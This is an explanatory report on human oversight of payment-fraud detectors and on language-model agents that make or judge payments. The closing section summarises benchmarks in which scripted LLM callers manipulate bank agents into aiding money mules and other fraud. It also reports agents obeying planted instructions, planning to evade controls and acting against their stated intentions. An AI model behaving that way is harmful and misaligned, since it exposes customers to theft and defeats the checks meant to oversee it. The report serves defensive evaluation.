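### Does it help to show reviewers the score?

Analysts worked faster with the score in both experiments, but seeing it lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021 and raised it by almost six in 2022.

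The different fraud rates alone don't explain this. If half of the payments in the 2022 experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of fraudulent payments and refused the same share of legitimate ones, their accuracy would have been about 65% without the score and 69% with it. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half of the cases are fraudulent. Chance may also have contributed, because the 2021 result was only weakly significant (*p* = 0.08).

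The gain in speed is uncertain too. The 2022 averages appear to include an assumed ten minutes for each payment passed to a senior analyst. The analysts passed on 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it, and that difference would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts also worked without the score first, so practice may have made them faster with it.

Explanations of the score were less useful. In the last stage of the 2022 experiment, the analysts also saw a list of the six features that had most affected each payment's score. These lists slowed them down, to between 58 and 67 seconds per payment, and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decision between 27% and 36% of the time with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone. The researchers also tried fake explanations, which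 listed random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of the IP address. Analysts did about as well with these as with the real ones. A firm that chose an explanation tool by asking its reviewers whether they liked it could easily buy one that slows them down without improving their decisions.

Showing reviewers the model's score can make them more accurate but less useful as a check on the model. Suppose the model misses 20% of frauds and a reviewer misses 50%. If their mistakes are independent, only 10% of frauds are missed by both. If the reviewer approves whatever the model scores low, both miss all 20% that the model misses. In practice their mistakes are never fully independent, since some frauds look genuine to both.

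The FSB's consultation uses the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a system's output. It suggests that firms reward staff for the quality of their reviews, record when they overrule the system, and check whether their oversight has any effect. A firm can also ask reviewers to record a verdict before they see the score, so that it gets an independent opinion and can measure how often seeing the score changes their verdict.

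### Sequential and parallel review

The retailer uses sequential review, in which people judge a payment only after the detector has flagged it. These reviewers can release genuine payments that the detector would have refused, but they never see the 200 frauds that the invented detector approves.

Parallel review, in which people judge payments independently of the detector, can find some of the fraud that the detector misses. A firm can give reviewers a sample of approved payments, or a mixture of flagged and approved payments without the detector's scores or decisions. The review can prevent a loss if the firm waits for the reviewer's verdict before acting on the payment, but otherwise the firm can only learn from it.

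Parallel review is particularly useful when a firm introduces a new model. The new model can score live payments for a few weeks while the old detector still makes the decisions, and reviewers can judge a sample without seeing either score. The sample should consist mostly of payments that one model would flag and the other would approve, because the firm can tell which model is better only from cases where they disagree. It should also include some payments that both would approve, or the firm won't find the frauds that both miss.

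Independent verdicts can help a firm estimate how much fraud nobody has noticed, much as biologists estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals. Suppose a sample contains 60 frauds that the detector flagged and 50 that reviewers identified, with 40 in both groups. The reviewers found 40 of the detector's 60, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all the frauds in the sample, the total is 50 ÷ ⅔ = 75. The detector and the reviewers found 70 different frauds between them, so about five remain hidden. The true number is probably higher, because frauds that the detector misses tend to be harder for people to spot too.

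### How many frauds would a 1% check find?

The RBI's FREE-AI framework suggests that people periodically check a sample of AI decisions, "e.g., 1%", to detect a model that is getting worse unnoticed. For a fraud detector, a random sample of this size would contain very few missed frauds. The table uses the invented detector, which catches 80% of frauds, and the fraud rates from the first section. It assumes reviewers recognise half the frauds in the sample.

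| Payments | Frauds missed per million payments | Missed frauds in a 1% sample | Frauds that reviewers recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| All card payments | 30 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Credit transfers | 4 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the invented example, reviewers would spend about 140 hours checking 9,942 approved payments, at 51 seconds each, and would recognise one fraud. For credit transfers, the firm would have to process about 50 million payments before its reviewers recognised one fraud.

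The check would also be slow to show that the detector was missing more fraud. If missed frauds doubled from 200 to 400, the average sample would contain four instead of two. But even with no increase, about 14% of samples would contain four or more, so the firm couldn't tell from one sample whether missed fraud had doubled.

A random 1% check works much better for faults that affect many payments. If a software update stops a data field from reaching the model, reviewers might notice within a few dozen cases. A 1% sample of all decisions would also include about 58 of the 5,795 flagged payments, about 50 of them genuine, so reviewers could see whether the detector had started to flag a new group of honest customers.

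The firm can find more fraud with the same effort by checking a larger share of riskier payments. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring approved payments contain 80 of the 200 missed frauds. If the firm checks half of these payments and 0.5% of the rest, it reviews 9,921 payments and the sample contains about 41 missed frauds instead of two. It can still estimate the total number of missed frauds by weighting each result, as with the randomly released payments in the section on cross-border payments. A fraud from the riskier group counts as two, and one from the rest counts as 200.

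The weight of 200 means the firm still knows little about low-scoring fraud, which is where evasion attacks and new methods are likely to be. The firm can choose some cases by signs that don't depend on the score, such as a first payment to a new account, a corridor the customer has never used or a disagreement between two models.

### Checks as permission to automate

Random checks can also help a firm decide which payments it can safely approve without human review. Deng (2026) simulates this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* The simulated firm checks a random share of payments and waits for the results. The firm lets the model approve payments below a certain score only if the firm has strong evidence that the fraud rate among them is below a limit. Everything else goes to reviewers.

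On one set of online payments, with a 2% limit and a three-day wait for results, total human work depended on the share checked.

| Share of payments checked at random | Share of payments that people review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Checking 5% gave the firm too little evidence to automate as much as it could have, while checking 20% or 30% took up much of the reviewers' time.

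On one day in the simulation, for example, the firm had 6,643 earlier checks of payments below the proposed score, and 85 of those payments had turned out to be fraudulent. The fraud rate was 1.3%, and its upper limit after allowing for chance was 1.9%, just under the permitted 2%. The model therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. People decided the other 490 and checked 308 of the approved ones, so they reviewed 798 in total.

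The checks were 15 days old on average, and fraudsters may have changed their methods since then. Deng proves that old checks can't guarantee today's fraud rate unless the firm assumes a limit on how fast the rate can change. The firm automated 84% of decisions on this set of payments when it assumed no change, but only 5% when it allowed for the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day.

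The simulation uses the true outcome of every checked payment, while real reviewers make mistakes and real disputes take weeks. Fraud was also far more common than in most payment systems, at almost 4%. To be 95% confident that less than 0.02% of its approved payments were fraudulent, a firm would need to check about 15,000 of them and find no fraud, even if the fraud rate never changed.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

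A reviewer may be less careful near the end of a shift than at the start. Public measurements of this among fraud analysts are hard to find, and recent research mostly simulates it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), for example, represents fatigue as a chance that a person's answer flips, and that chance changes as the work goes on. This is useful for designing software, but it doesn't show how quickly real analysts tire.

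Long queues can also reduce the quality of review even when nobody is tired. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who check AI output in general, assumes that each minute spent on one case delays all the cases behind it. Reviewers in the model therefore check less when the queue is long. A fraud team would then check least during an attack, when the queue contains the most fraud. A fraudster might cause this deliberately by making many small suspicious payments before a large one.

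In the standard set-up of *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, the firm employs six analysts, and the alerts would keep five fully busy. With only three analysts, the team can handle at most three in five alerts, and the rest pile up. The simulator assumes a median of six minutes per case, far longer than the averages in the retailer's experiment. The researchers found no public source for this figure and say all their staffing results depend on it.

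The tiered thresholds in the previous section sent 7,500 of every million payments to reviewers. Reviewing them would take about 106 hours at 51 seconds each, or about 900 hours under the simulator's assumptions. This difference affects staffing, so a firm should time its own reviewers before it sets its thresholds.

### Which payments should go to a person?

Human review helps most on payments where a reviewer is much more likely than the model to be right. Sending people the payments the model is least sure about is the simplest way to divide the work, but people may find those payments just as difficult. Suppose there is time to review one of two payments. The model has a 60% chance of being right about the first, and a reviewer has a 62% chance. For the second, the chances are 80% and 95%. The reviewer adds 15 percentage points on the second payment and only 2 on the first, even though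 the model is less sure about the first.

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that tries to make this comparison for each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for fraud teams called DeCCaF. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a particular kind of case. A scheduling program then assigns the whole batch to minimize the expected cost of mistakes without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

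Many earlier methods needed every analyst to judge every case in the training data, which few firms could afford. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's verdict per case. Alves and colleagues also train the fraud model on all the cases instead of specialising it in the ones it will decide. A specialised model would be worst at the cases normally sent to analysts, so it would perform badly if several analysts were absent.

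In tests with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. The cases were artificial bank account applications rather than payments. The researchers simulated the analysts because there are no large public records of real reviewers' decisions. Alves (2023) had earlier released *FiFAR*, a dataset with 50 simulated fraud analysts and 300 test scenarios, for the same reason. Simulated analysts make mistakes according to a formula, which another model may learn more easily than a real person's habits. The tests therefore show that the method can work if analysts have consistent strengths, but not whether real fraud analysts have them.

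A system that keeps learning while it assigns cases gets human verdicts only on the cases it sends to reviewers. If it stops sending them one kind of payment, it gets no new verdicts to show that it should start again. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem together with queues, and accounts for delays as well as review costs. A firm can reduce the problem by sending reviewers a few randomly chosen payments of every kind.

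### When there are only seconds to decide

A person who needs 51 seconds to review a payment can't finish in time if the payment must arrive within ten seconds. The bank can hold the payment, let it through and investigate afterwards, or restrict the account.

Investigating a payment after it has gone through doesn't delay anyone, but the money may be gone. If the reviewer finds fraud, the bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze what is left and can stop further payments. Reviewing afterwards is more useful against a series of small frauds than against a single large one. Restricting the account can stop a series from continuing, but an honest customer then can't pay for anything from it.

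Under the UK's Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, a bank can delay a sterling transfer within the UK until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. By the end of the first business day after receiving the order, it must establish reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody else has defrauded or deceived the payer. It can use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, before deciding whether to make the payment. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, and it must cover any resulting interest or charges.

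The EU's current payment rules have no similar four-day extension. An ordinary euro transfer must normally reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day, and an instant transfer within ten seconds. If the bank is still suspicious when the time runs out, it must execute the payment or refuse it. The planned Payment Services Regulation would require banks to suspend suspicious payments (see the previous section). In both the EU and the UK, a bank can also block a card or other means of payment if it suspects fraudulent use and its contract with the customer allows blocking.

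Delaying an authorised push payment may help mainly by separating the victim from the fraudster's pressure. But fraudsters often tell victims what to say if the bank calls, so a reviewer who only asks whether the payment is genuine may learn nothing. *PixSim* assumes that analysts stop 55% of flagged payments in which a fraudster has manipulated the payer, compared with 85% of those from hijacked accounts. These figures are guesses too, but it is plausible that analysts stop a larger share of payments from hijacked accounts, because those often come from an unfamiliar device.

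### When the law requires a person

Data protection law can also require human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A firm can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

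Refusing a single card purchase probably doesn't have a significant effect in this sense, but freezing somebody's only account may well have one.

The UK relaxed its version of this rule in February 2026. Firms can now make significant decisions by software alone in more situations, though stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Firms must still tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention.

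A reviewer who approves everything the model recommends may not satisfy these laws. The test under the British rules is whether a person was meaningfully involved, and spending a few seconds clicking "confirm" probably wouldn't count. The firm therefore has both legal and practical reasons to check how often reviewers disagree with the model and whether they are right when they do.

### Testing reviewers with planted cases

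A firm can test its reviewers by having a red team place staged fraudulent payments in the queue. These payments need believable histories, devices and addresses, and reviewers shouldn't know which ones are staged. The share of staged frauds that reviewers refuse estimates *s* in the cost formula. If the team also adds matched genuine payments, as in other red-team exercises, the share of those that reviewers refuse estimates *f*.

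The team should control the accounts and phone numbers in the staged cases, so that a reviewer who calls the customer reaches a tester instead of a stranger. It should also mark the cases as tests in a record that reviewers can't see.

Planted frauds should be a small share of the queue. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so reviewers who suddenly see a lot of fraud may become more alert than usual. If a team normally sees 150 frauds in every 1,000 cases, adding ten more will hardly change what reviewers expect. Planting so few makes the test take longer, but its results will be closer to ordinary performance.

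The team can also test how much the score influences reviewers. Suppose it plants 60 frauds and shows reviewers a low score for a random half and a high score for the rest. If reviewers catch 12 of the 30 with low scores and 21 of the 30 with high scores, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 54. Although the interval is wide, this result would be good evidence that reviewers rely on the score and would miss many frauds that had already deceived the model.

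The team can measure fatigue by spreading similar cases randomly across the shift and comparing the results by hour and queue length. If reviewers catch 60% of planted frauds in their first two hours and 40% in their last two, the firm could shorten shifts or give people different work in between. It would need about 100 planted frauds in each period to be reasonably sure that a difference of this size wasn't chance. The firm should report the results for reviewers as a group, because reviewers who fear that their job depends on any case that might be a test could protect themselves by refusing every payment that looks odd.

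## What changes when language-model agents make payments or judge them?

Until recently, people who built fraud detectors or reviewed payments could usually assume that a person was completing each purchase. Now a language-model agent can shop for a customer. In such an agent, a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. A bank can also use an agent to answer customers and change their accounts under a written policy, and a red team can use one to play the fraudster.

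The consequences of an error depend on the agent's role. An honest shopping agent can look like a thief, which can lead a firm to refuse a genuine purchase. A bank's agent can give a thief control of an account. In a red-team exercise, an agent that plays the fraudster badly can make a weak detector look safe.

### What a shop no longer sees

Most shopping agents still wait for a person to confirm the purchase or take over to pay, according to *Safeguarding agentic commerce* (2026) by Ravelin, which sells fraud detection to online shops. Even so, the shop can lose much of the data its detector normally uses.

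If the agent sends the order directly to the shop's systems, the customer never opens the shop's website. The shop still gets the list of items, order value, contact details, payment method, and billing and delivery addresses. It may not get an account ID, device data, IP address or record of how the customer browsed. How much is missing depends on the protocol connecting the agent to the shop. Ravelin reported in June that Google planned to share device and session data through its protocol, while OpenAI's protocol provided no extra data for the shop's own checks.

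An agent can also use the shop's website through a browser. If the browser runs on the agent company's server, the shop sees the server's device and location instead of the customer's. If it runs on the customer's computer, the shop still sees the customer's device and location, but the clicks and typing come from software.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared how seven browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a test website. Three of the agents pasted text instead of typing it. Three others pressed keys less than 10 milliseconds apart on average, much faster than the students. With all seven agents, the pointer jumped straight to each target instead of moving across the page as it would for a person.

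A classifier that used only this behaviour distinguished the agents from the students, and from each other, almost perfectly on the tasks it was trained on. On a task outside its training data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser data, such as screen size and fonts, raised the score to at least 0.93. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tool fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself.

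A shop may therefore be able to recognise an agent, but that doesn't tell it whether the purchase is fraudulent.

### Why honest agents may be over-flagged

Ravelin describes a customer who logs in to a shop and then hands control to an agent on a distant server. The detector registers a new device, a new location and robotic clicks on a familiar account, much as it would if a thief had taken over the account. Many shops also have defences against all bots, because few honest customers used bots in the past.

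The card can look unusual too. Stripe completes agents' purchases with a one-time virtual card, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*. A new card number has no history, so the detector's running totals for that card start at zero. If the shop refuses the payment, the agent might try again within seconds, which could look like card testing.

When a language-model agent makes a payment, step-up authentication may fail because nobody is at the screen to enter a passcode. The agent might then buy from another shop without telling the customer, so the first shop would never get a complaint about the false decline.

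Purchases that start in a chatbot may be riskier, but that doesn't justify blocking them all. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports figures from Riskified, another seller of fraud detection. At one ticket seller, visitors sent by language models were 2.3 times as risky as visitors from Google search. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary purchases is fraudulent. At 2.3 times that rate, a shop that blocked 10,000 purchases by agents would stop 23 frauds and refuse 9,977 genuine purchases. (Riskified's figure may say little about agents, because many of those visitors may have completed the purchase themselves.)

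A shop can exempt agents from its rules against bots if it can verify which agent it is dealing with. Under a standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, so the shop can confirm that an order came from, say, ChatGPT. But signing is voluntary, and a signature doesn't show whether the person behind the agent is using a stolen card. Banks including NatWest and Bank of America want firms to disclose when an agent takes part in a payment, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

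In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026), who works on fraud risk at American Express, tested a detector for agents' purchases. The test assigned about 1.3 million artificial card payments to simulated agents with spending limits and permitted uses, and added five kinds of attack. The detector rejected every attack that broke an explicit rule about what the agent could do. But it approved 27% of payments by compromised agents, whose credentials were still valid, and 35% of fraudulent payments overall.

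It also refused 1.03% of genuine payments or sent them for review. Ogunsusi calls this rate low, but it would give the invented firm from the first section about 10,300 false alarms per million payments, twice as many as before. The rate could be higher for real agents, which look suspicious because of missing data and robotic browsing. The honest payments in the test had neither trait, because they were ordinary card payments with agent details attached.

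### FraudBench: an agent that serves a bank's customers

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests agents that handle requests for an artificial bank. It is a separate project from Zeng and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, described earlier. The bank has 125 fictional customers, 126 accounts and 698 policy documents. The agent's 17 tools let it verify identities, change contact details, unfreeze cards, change PINs, move money and pass cases to a person. It must find the policy that applies and check that the request complies. To verify a caller, for example, it must match two of four personal details and log the check.

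Pai and Xian wrote 150 attacks by hand and used 107. Ninety cover ten kinds of fraud, with nine tasks for each. Some of these break a single precise rule, for example by requesting a cash withdrawal limit that is $10 too high. The other 17 are longer chained attacks, in which something earlier in the conversation makes a later request unsafe. For example, a caller might admit that the money in an account is somebody else's payroll, then ask to move it to another account with the same owner. The policy would normally allow that transfer, but the agent should now refuse it.

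The table shows how many attacks each agent handled safely. The agents used two of Google's Gemini models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Attacks | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money mules (9) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Authorised push payment fraud (9) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| False claims by customers (9) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
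| Account takeover (9) | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Card fraud (9) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Chained attacks (17) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All 107 tasks | 69 (64.5%) | 62 (57.9%) | 57 (53.3%) | 53 (49.5%) |

The agents failed between 35.5% and 50.5% of the tasks, but these figures are not exact rates of fraud allowed. An agent can also fail without moving money, by revealing protected data, missing the signs of fraud or giving a human colleague the wrong reason for passing on a case. A language model graded the transcripts, and the researchers hadn't yet added their planned automatic check of the agents' actions, so some conversations graded as safe may have included a forbidden transfer or disclosure.

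Each agent had only one attempt at each task, so small differences between the totals mean little. The gap between the best and worst agents is 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28 if the results are independent. The evidence of weakness against money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts, is more convincing because every agent failed at least seven of the nine money-mule tasks.

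In these tests, the agent's searches returned the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them among all 698 documents, its score fell to 51%. Pai and Xian attribute the drop to poor searching, but only 21 of the 107 tasks list the documents the agent needs, so this explanation needs more testing.

FraudBench does not measure how often agents refuse honest customers. Its published tests contain only attacks, so a high score may just mean that an agent refuses too many requests. Pai and Xian plan to add genuine requests matched to the attacks.

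### A language model as the fraudster

GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played every caller in FraudBench. A script gave it an identity, a goal, some facts and ways to put pressure on the agent, and told it to change its approach during the attack. The caller couldn't look up the bank's records, so it could learn a customer's protected details only if the agent revealed them.

The caller adapts within a conversation but doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, unlike the FRAUD-RLA attack, which learns from failed payments. A real criminal could call the same bank 50 times and find out which excuses work.

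Pai and Xian say that models with heavy safety training, such as Claude Fable 5, often refuse to play a fraudulent customer. A red team could mistake these refusals for successful defences, so they checked by hand that GPT-5.4 Nano delivered the attacks. However, they also used it as the grader, and it might overlook the same dangers in both roles.

A bank could use a simulated caller to run thousands of conversations at little cost, but it would need many different scripts because repeating the same attacks adds little information.

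### Scoring a whole conversation

The chained attacks suggest that a bank should consider the whole conversation before its agent acts. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a small decision-tree model that does this. It sorts an agent's planned actions into allow, restrict and block using two thresholds, much like the tiered thresholds for payments.

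The model stopped 92% of attacks and took 4.6 milliseconds per check, compared with about 43 for detectors that used a language model. A payment firm could probably achieve similar speeds because the model is small, but it is much less likely to stop 92% of attacks. The test sessions were artificial, half of them contained an attack, and they involved files, emails and web pages rather than payments. The researchers also designed the model's inputs around the attacks they had written. One input measures the gap between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside, and one of the attacks consists of those two steps.

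### Agentic Commerce Bench: when the agent is the victim

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) studies agents that buy online services without asking a person to confirm each payment. Srivastava and Paul, who work at Gordon AI, based their artificial traffic on summary data from 1,068 real payments. The median payment was $0.007. The agent pays before it receives the service, and nobody can reverse the payment.

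The benchmark has 20 kinds of attack. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but takes more than it should. The researchers combined payment checks, such as comparing the price to the agent's usual spending, with a check of the agent's written reasoning. They set the thresholds using only honest sessions, aiming to flag at most 10% of them and block about 1%.

| Type of attack | Share of sessions flagged |
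|---|---|
| Broken rules | Over the spending limit 90%; too many payments 11%; purchase outside the agent's permitted area 3%; substituted payee 6%; replayed payment request 96%; false identity 100% |
| Evasion | Gradually rising amounts 89%; split payments 53%; changing payees 0%; disguised services 6% |
| Dishonest but genuine seller | Overcharging 3%; higher prices for some buyers 6%; invented fees 0%; charges added in stages 43%; exploiting retries 100%; cheaper service than the one paid for 4% |
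| Manipulated or misbehaving agent | Obeying planted instructions 38%; planning to evade controls 72%; acting against its stated intention 59%; tampered tool description 35% |

These figures imply that the detectors flagged about 249 of the 646 attack sessions, or 39%. For eight of the 20 kinds of attack, they did no better than chance. Each percentage in the table is uncertain by about 19 points because there were only around 30 sessions of each kind.

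The detectors also flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and blocked 0.9%. In two repeats with new artificial traffic, they flagged up to 7.6% of honest sessions and blocked up to 1.9%. In the first test, they flagged about twice as many attacks as honest sessions, but only because more than a fifth of all sessions contained an attack. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, the detectors would raise about 170 false alarms for each attack they caught.

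The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The detector can spot a false identity just by comparing the claimed identity with the authenticated account. The check that catches sellers exploiting retries looks for duplicate payments, but it also flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice.

Overcharging is hard to detect because honest prices change too. About 15% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price, while dishonest sellers charged 15 to 70% extra. The price check tolerated increases of up to 45%, but that may not fully explain the 3% detection rate. If the overcharges were spread evenly over their range, almost half would exceed 45%.

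The researchers also compared four ways to find attacks in the agent's reasoning. A keyword list and garak, a widely used security scanner from Nvidia, found none. Garak did detect an attempt to make a model ignore its restrictions, but not a plan to split a payment to stay below a limit. The researchers' own pattern matcher caught 20% of attacks on average and flagged no honest reasoning, while a language model caught 26% but flagged 13% of honest reasoning. The reasoning samples contained only 51 different texts, so the results are weak evidence of whether the pattern matcher or the language model is better.

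Human review of each payment cost more than it protected. At an assumed $1 per review, running the detectors on the test traffic cost $138 and protected $18 of payments. The break-even point was a median payment of about five cents. For smaller payments, Srivastava and Paul suggest waiting until there is enough evidence against an agent to justify reviewing its activity as a whole.

They released the fixed attacks and the detectors but withheld the program that adapts attacks to a detector. They argue that releasing the fixed attacks does more good than harm because practitioners already know these methods. Withholding the adaptive program is a sensible precaution, since criminals could use it, but it also prevents other researchers from using it to measure how much worse the detectors perform against an attacker who adapts.

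### Which results are likely to hold for real payments?

Results that follow from how a system works should still hold. For example, a purchase sent directly to a shop's systems has no typing pattern, whoever the customer is. A check on the seller's identity can't reveal that a genuine seller has overcharged.

The percentages are much less reliable, especially for honest customers. Real customers do things designers may not think to simulate, such as sending an agent to buy 12 identical gifts for 12 addresses. Simulations that leave out such purchases probably underestimate the false positive rate. Detection rates could be wrong in either direction. Real criminals adapt more than simulated ones, but FraudBench tests the agent alone, and a real bank has other defences, such as a fraud detector that could still stop a transfer the agent had allowed.

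Failing a red-team test is stronger evidence about an agent than passing one. If a small language model with a script can persuade the agent to help a money mule, a criminal probably can too, as long as the deployed agent has tools and rules similar to those in the test. An agent that resists the small model may still give in to a more persistent criminal.

The results also depend on the type of payment. Srivastava and Paul expect overcharging to be easier to detect at an ordinary checkout, where the detector can compare the order with a recorded quote before any money moves. But if the payment can be reversed, a customer could buy something through an agent and then falsely claim that the agent acted without permission. Their benchmark doesn't include this kind of fraud.

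Six banks warned in September that it is unclear who is liable when an agent's purchase goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). Wells Fargo has since told its customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, as PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports. A signed record of what the customer authorised would help settle disputes over these purchases. Ravelin describes a Google standard called AP2 that can provide one, but says it is unknown how widely firms will adopt it.
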